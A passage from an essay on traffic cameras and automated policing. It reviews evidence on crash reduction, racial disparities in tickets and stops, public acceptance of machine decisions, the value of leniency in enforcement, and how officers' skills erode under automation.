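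Studies often overstate how well cameras work because authorities tend to put them where there have recently been many crashes, and some of those sites were just unlucky. Suppose 100 junctions each average four crashes a year, and the city installs cameras at the few that happened to have eight last year. Those junctions would probably fall back to about four even if the cameras had no effect, and a simple before-and-after comparison would make it look as if the cameras had halved crashes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Good studies correct for it by comparing the camera sites with similar sites that have no camera.

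Cheng Keat Tang's *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (2017) used crash records from across Great Britain to estimate that another 1,000 cameras would prevent about 1,130 collisions and 190 deaths a year. The benefit faded with distance from the camera, with some sign of extra collisions further away, perhaps because drivers brake for the camera and then speed up again.

Red-light cameras have a more complicated effect, because drivers who brake hard to avoid a fine may be hit from behind. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, summarises a review of 38 studies, most of them American. The last row of the table comes from CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that draws on a 2020 review by Ellen Cohn and colleagues.

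| Outcome | Change with red-light cameras |
|---|---|
| Drivers running red lights | −61% |
| Right-angle crashes | −24% |
| Right-angle crashes with injuries | −29% |
| Rear-end crashes | +19% |
| All crashes with injuries | −20% |
| All crashes | No statistically significant change |

These results are compatible if the cameras replace some dangerous side-on collisions with milder rear-end ones. However, Goldenbeld et al. (2019) combined 18 newer studies in *Recent Evidence on Red Light Camera Safety Effects* and did find a 12 per cent fall in total crashes.

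A natural experiment in Houston was less favourable to red-light cameras. Voters ended the city's programme in a referendum, which removed all the cameras at once, whether or not their junctions had recently been dangerous. Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher analysed 12 years of accident data in *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks* (2020). They found that the cameras changed the mix of accidents, but found no evidence that the cameras reduced the total number of accidents or injuries. The study covers only one city, but its design avoids the site-selection problem that weakens many of the studies in the reviews. The safety case is therefore stronger for speed cameras than for red-light cameras.

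In *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, Sutton and Tilahun (2022) studied Chicago's red-light and speed cameras for the city. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of their report, also titled *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, the speed cameras prevented 36 crashes with deaths or severe injuries, 68 with moderate injuries and 100 with minor ones. CBS News' *UIC Study Shows Little Relationship Between Chicago Speed Cameras' Safety Impact* reports a 15 per cent reduction in fatal and serious crashes, based on data from 2015 to 2017.

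A cruder comparison gives a similar result. Ionescu (2022) reports in *Study: Speed Cameras Save Lives* that between 2012–13 and 2018–19, fatal and serious crashes rose by 2 per cent near Chicago's speed cameras and by 21 per cent across the city. If the camera sites would otherwise have followed the city's trend, they had about 16 per cent fewer such crashes than expected. The results may be similar partly by chance, since this comparison does not correct for regression to the mean.

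The researchers found little relationship between how many tickets a Chicago camera issued and how much it improved safety. This is plausible because a camera that every driver obeys issues no tickets but may still prevent many crashes. John Greenfield, a Chicago transport journalist, argues that the number of fines from each camera should fall as drivers learn, according to Planetizen (2025). A camera that still issues thousands of tickets after several years may be on a road whose design encourages speeding, and a narrower lane or a speed hump might work better there.

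### Camera tickets and police stops by race

Chicago also provides the best direct comparison of cameras with police officers. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) used mobile-phone location data to estimate who drives on each street, then compared those drivers with the ones ticketed by speed cameras and the ones stopped by police.

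| Group that makes up half the drivers on a road | Its share of camera tickets | Its share of police stops |
|---|---|---|
| Black drivers | About 54% | About 70% |
| White drivers | About 50% | Under 20% |

On a road where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers were about 17 per cent more likely than other drivers to get a camera ticket, but more than twice as likely to be stopped by police. Levinson, who co-wrote the study, concludes that cameras "don't have racial bias". That goes slightly further than the results support, because the excess in camera tickets is unexplained. His co-author Nebiyou Tilahun suggested that something they did not measure, such as drivers' ages, might account for it, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*.

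The two datasets also differ in how race was determined. Police record a driver's race in their stop reports, but cameras don't, so the researchers inferred it from the neighbourhood where the city sent the ticket. This could make the camera results less accurate, but the errors would have to be very large to hide a gap as big as the one in police stops.

The study's more serious limit is that it doesn't show how fast each group was driving. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) does, using location and speed data sent every few seconds from the phones of 222,838 Florida drivers for Lyft, an American ride-hailing company. Compared with white drivers going at the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a speeding citation and paid 23 to 34 per cent more in fines. Differences in accidents and repeat offences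 did not explain the gap.

Based on this study, the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, suggests that speed cameras could reduce selective enforcement. It also cautions that the findings may not hold outside Florida or for people who don't drive for Lyft. The findings probably vary by place. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compared speeding stops with measured driving in ten American cities. Police in Mesa, Arizona, made more speeding stops in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents than driving behaviour would predict, while police in Houston made more than predicted in whiter neighbourhoods. On average, the ten cities showed a slight disparity in the same direction as Mesa's.

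### How a neutral camera leads to unequal penalties

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, analysed tickets from Chicago's red-light and speed cameras between 2015 and 2019. Residents of majority-Black ZIP codes received 38 per cent of the tickets, although those ZIP codes had 27 per cent of the city's households (Streetsblog Chicago, 2022).

This is compatible with the finding that the drivers ticketed by cameras roughly match the drivers on the road. A driver who passes eight cameras a day can expect four times as many tickets as an equally careful driver who passes two. Sutton and Tilahun found no significant difference in tickets per passing vehicle between cameras in majority-Black and majority-white areas, after accounting for features such as nearby freeways. But households in majority-Black areas still received more tickets. The study had no data on how far or where each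 household drove. Neighbourhoods with fewer chain grocery stores nearby got more tickets, possibly because their residents had to drive further to shop.

Red-light cameras within 350 feet of a freeway issued 170 per cent more tickets than comparable cameras elsewhere. These freeway cameras made up 21 per cent of the red-light cameras in majority-Black areas, but 10 per cent in majority-white areas and 8 per cent in majority-Latino areas. ProPublica also pointed to road design, but Streetsblog Chicago disputes that road width is to blame for the disparities.

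Operating hours also affect who gets tickets, even if nobody intends them to. Chicago's speed cameras near parks run from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. every day, while those near schools run from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on school days. There are about 180 school days a year, so a park camera operates for nearly three times as many hours. In majority-Latino areas, 71 per cent of the speed cameras were near schools, compared with about a third elsewhere, which probably helps explain why cameras in those areas issued fewer tickets.

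The same fine is also harder on a poorer driver, who is more likely to pay it late. In Chicago, low-income residents incurred late fees on 46 per cent of their tickets and upper-income residents on 17 per cent. Suppose a late fee doubles a $100 fine and two people with equal driving habits get one ticket each year:

| | Lower income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $25,000 | $100,000 |
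| Chance of a late fee | 46% | 17% |
| Average cost of one ticket | $146 | $117 |
| Share of income | 0.58% | 0.12% |

A camera treats two drivers alike when it issues them the same fine, but a driver who earns a fifth as much as the other loses five times as large a share of their income. Finland avoids much of this disparity by linking fines for serious speeding to the driver's income. Chicago tried a programme that halved fines and forgave some debts for low-income residents. The discount had apparently lapsed by March 2025, when Greenfield was suggesting that the city bring it back.

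Sutton and Tilahun recommended examining the cameras near freeways more closely. They also suggested that fines reflect how dangerous the manoeuvre was, so that a driver who fails to stop fully before turning right would pay less than one who drives straight through a red light. According to the University of Sydney (2024), Levinson warned that the choice of camera locations may introduce bias. A city could check for this by publishing the crash and speed data used to choose each location.

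### Do cameras replace roadside stops?

The argument that cameras reduce violent encounters with police assumes that police make fewer stops once cameras enforce the rules. But in Chicago, which has had speed cameras since 2013, traffic stops rose from under 200,000 in 2016 to more than 570,000 in 2023.

More than half the traffic stops in 2023 concerned number plates, registration or equipment, which speed cameras don't check. Levinson proposes automating these checks too. That would remove the official reason for many stops, but it could repeatedly fine people who can't afford to fix a broken light.

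Police may also want to keep making the stops. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed officers to stop a car for a real traffic offence even if they were hoping to find drugs or a gun. Joh (2019), in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, expects officers to object to losing this power. So even when a camera makes a stop unnecessary, someone still has to tell officers not to make it. Illinois legislators proposed a bill to ban stops based only on minor offences such as improper registration.

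### Acceptance and legitimacy

Traffic cameras can lose public support even when they prevent crashes. The number of American municipalities using red-light cameras fell from 533 in 2012 to 345 in 2020, according to figures that Sutton and Tilahun cite, and by July 2021 eleven states had banned or restricted traffic cameras. Places that gave them up complained of costs, doubtful benefits and a lack of openness about how the programmes worked.

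"Legitimacy" has two meanings in this debate. In the descriptive sense, an authority is legitimate if people accept it. The psychologist Tom Tyler, whom Joh quotes, defines this as people's feeling that it is "entitled to be deferred to and obeyed". In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it deserves that acceptance. An authority can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. For years, English drivers paid fines based on readings from motorway cameras that sometimes applied the wrong limit, so their acceptance showed only that they didn't know about the fault. Voters can also reject a camera even if it saves lives.

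Tyler's research suggests that people care about how fairly an authority treats them, often more than about whether the decision goes their way. Researchers call this perceived fairness procedural justice and usually divide it into voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives.

Neutrality is the easiest element of procedural justice for a machine to provide, at least in the narrow sense of applying the same rule to every car. Voice means being able to give one's side before the decision. Software can collect a driver's explanation, but this is pointless unless a person or program can act on it. An officer at the roadside hears the explanation immediately, while a driver fined by post may wait months to be heard.

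A machine can be programmed to be polite. The Hangzhou robot thanked a pedestrian who stepped back, and it can't sneer or lose its temper. But it also called out riders in front of everyone at the junction, which some would find humiliating even if the wording was courteous.

Trustworthy motives are harder to show because a camera has none, so people look at the motives of the agency behind it. If the supplier takes a share of each fine, or the city keeps a camera that brings in money without reducing crashes, drivers have good reason to doubt that safety is the aim. An agency could earn more trust by removing such cameras than by rewording its letters.

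Two trials tested whether a courteous script improves drivers' views of the police. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues, in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (2013), randomly assigned 60 police breath-testing operations in Queensland to use either normal practice or such a script. Drivers who heard the script viewed the police more favourably. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran a similar trial in Scotland and reported in 2015 that it had not improved trust. Drivers there were, if anything, less satisfied. Since these scripts don't work reliably for human officers, an agency shouldn't expect much from giving one to a robot.

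### Experiments on machine decisions

Zoë Hobson, Julia Yesberg, Ben Bradford and Jonathan Jackson tested people's reactions to police algorithms in *Artificial fairness?* (2021). In an online experiment, participants read about a police decision. The researchers varied whether an officer or an algorithm had made it and whether it turned out well. People considered the same decision less fair and less appropriate when the algorithm made it. But those who read about a successful use of an algorithm were more supportive of police using such technology in general.

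That second result suggests that opposition may fade as people get used to the machines. In Digital Trends' *Robotic police officers are slowly being normalized*, Matthew Guariglia of EFF warns that presenting police robots as fun novelties makes robotic policing seem normal before anyone has settled who answers for its mistakes. Familiarity may increase the robots' descriptive legitimacy without giving people better reasons to accept them.

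A later experiment, reported in Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach's *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2023), comes closer to the choices agencies face. It compared four ways of making decisions in scenarios about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee relocation: a person deciding alone, a machine's prediction with a lot of human involvement, the same with little human involvement, and a machine deciding alone. Participants rated the combination with a lot of human involvement as fairest and the machine alone as least fair. Beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference. Participants rated human decisions as less fair in the policing scenario than in the other two, so human decision-making had less of an advantage there.

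These results support keeping a person in the process. However, participants judged a description of human involvement and could not see whether it worked, and it did not work in New York's bus-lane cases.

Public acceptance also depends on who uses the machine. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,200 people for *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (2023) and found that they preferred a local sheriff's use of AI to the FBI's. Telling respondents whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use the system properly made no detectable difference. This suggests that public approval is weak evidence that a scheme is sound, since an agency's competence strongly affects whether innocent people get fined.

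Research on courts suggests how people might react to an automated appeal. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), by Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,822 participants, who trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, although they recognised that algorithms would be faster and cheaper. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases. A parent contesting a fine over a child's seatbelt might likewise have little trust in an automated appeal, which might be better suited to a dispute about a misread number plate.

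Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found a similar gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). People rated an AI judge as fairer when it held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret, which narrowed the gap. The remaining preference for humans seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that a machine can't listen. If so, more accurate and thorough machines could win over many of the people who now object to them.

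All these participants judged imagined cases. Someone who has just received a 550-dollar fine may care more about whether it is wrong than about who decided it. None of the experiments tested a traffic camera the participants already knew, or a robot giving orders in the street, so their results can't be used to predict how a particular city will react.

### Should a machine punish every breach?

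Cameras and robots could eventually detect nearly every breach of some rules. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that this would be a mistake, because inefficiency in enforcement has value that governments should preserve. Legislators wrote many laws assuming that officers would catch only some offenders and forgive some of those. People are also better than machines at taking context into account. If an agency automates one step of enforcement, the paper argues, it should keep or increase the inefficiency in other steps.

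The part of their argument about penalties can be put in numbers:

expected yearly penalty = offences × chance of detection × fine

Suppose a driver goes slightly over the limit 500 times a year, police detect one offence in 1,000, and the fine is 200 dollars. The driver can expect to pay 100 dollars a year. If a machine detected every offence and the fine stayed the same, the driver would owe 100,000 dollars. The fine would have to fall to 20 cents to keep the yearly total at 100 dollars. Most drivers would slow down long before they owed 100,000 dollars, and the cameras are meant to make them slow down. But if the first notice took three weeks to arrive, this driver would already have committed nearly thirty offences and owe almost 6,000 dollars. Janine, the mother fined over her daughter's seatbelt, had a milder version of this problem.

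Legislators could lower the fine and send the notice sooner, because a small penalty that drivers expect to receive may change behaviour more than a large one they expect to escape. But they have to act before the cameras go up. Western Australia began reviewing its penalties only after it had started issuing fines.

The case for preserving officers' discretion to be lenient also has to account for evidence that they use it unequally. In Florida, the speeding fine jumps at 10 mph over the limit, and highway patrol officers often spare drivers the higher fine by recording 9 mph over. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello found in *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021) that minority drivers were less likely to get this discount than white drivers. They estimated that 42 per cent of the officers discriminated.

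One alternative is to program leniency into the system. Hot Air's *Why robocops need to be less efficient than human cops* (2014), a blog post that quotes Hartzog, considers ticketing only one speeder in four at random. It then asks what officials would say to the family of someone killed by a speeder whom the program had let go. Officials already face this question because police miss most speeders, but it is harder to answer when a computer recorded the offence and was programmed to ignore it.

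A fixed tolerance is easier to defend than choosing whom to fine by lottery, because it ignores the least dangerous offences. Chicago's rules set a $35 fine for driving 6 to 10 mph over the limit, but until 2021 the city ticketed only drivers going at least 10 mph over. It also gives first-time speeders a warning instead of a fine. Both rules apply to everyone, whatever their race, and officials can change them openly. Drivers with a good excuse still need someone to hear it, which is easier to organise when there are fewer fines.

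*Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes limiting the number of searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. A similar cap on automated fines would push an agency to reserve fines for the most dangerous drivers. But unless the cap exempted serious offences, someone caught driving at twice the speed limit late in the year might go unpunished because the agency had already reached its cap.

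Hartzog and his colleagues also worry about the enforcement of unjust laws. People have changed such laws partly by disobeying them, which is hard if a machine prevents disobedience or punishes it instantly. This concern matters much more for drones that enforce restrictions on protests, or software that fines everyone in a banned gathering, than for cameras that catch speeding outside a school. A legislature could reasonably accept near-total enforcement for dangerous driving and refuse it for rules that limit political activity.

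### What officers may forget

Police officers spend most of their time on patrol and routine service, not on catching criminals, and machines can take over much of that work. Joh argues that as software issues tickets, writes reports and flags people as suspicious, officers will lose the skills they no longer practise. She compares them to a metalworker who once shaped parts by hand and now minds the machine that does it.

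American courts often defer to officers' judgement about what is suspicious because of their training and experience. *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), which allowed police to stop and frisk people on reasonable suspicion, relied partly on the long experience of the detective who had watched three men outside a shop. An officer who stops someone because a program flagged them has shown no such expertise. Joh concludes that courts would have to reconsider their deference.

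Joh also expects police to lose contact with the public. Officers get to know people partly through dull tasks such as helping after a minor accident. She doubts that officers freed from these tasks would spend more time talking to residents, because the tasks are often the reason they talk. Small departments might keep only a few officers to run the machines. In large cities, cheaper enforcement could lead to more of it, with fewer people to complain to. Her argument about lost contact is weakest for traffic stops in places like Chicago, where many Black drivers would probably prefer less contact with the police.

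Joh's claim about lost skills was a prediction, and the best evidence on the subject comes from other jobs. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. But the doctors' task resembles that of an officer who checks images with software that highlights suspicious objects.

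Investigators' loss of skill matters most when the software is wrong. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* opens with the case of Angela Lipps, whom officers arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 after AI linked her to a bank fraud case in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. An investigator who regularly built cases without the software would have been better prepared to question its match. A police department could preserve that ability by having officers work some cases without the software and comparing the results, though this would use some of the time automation was meant to save.
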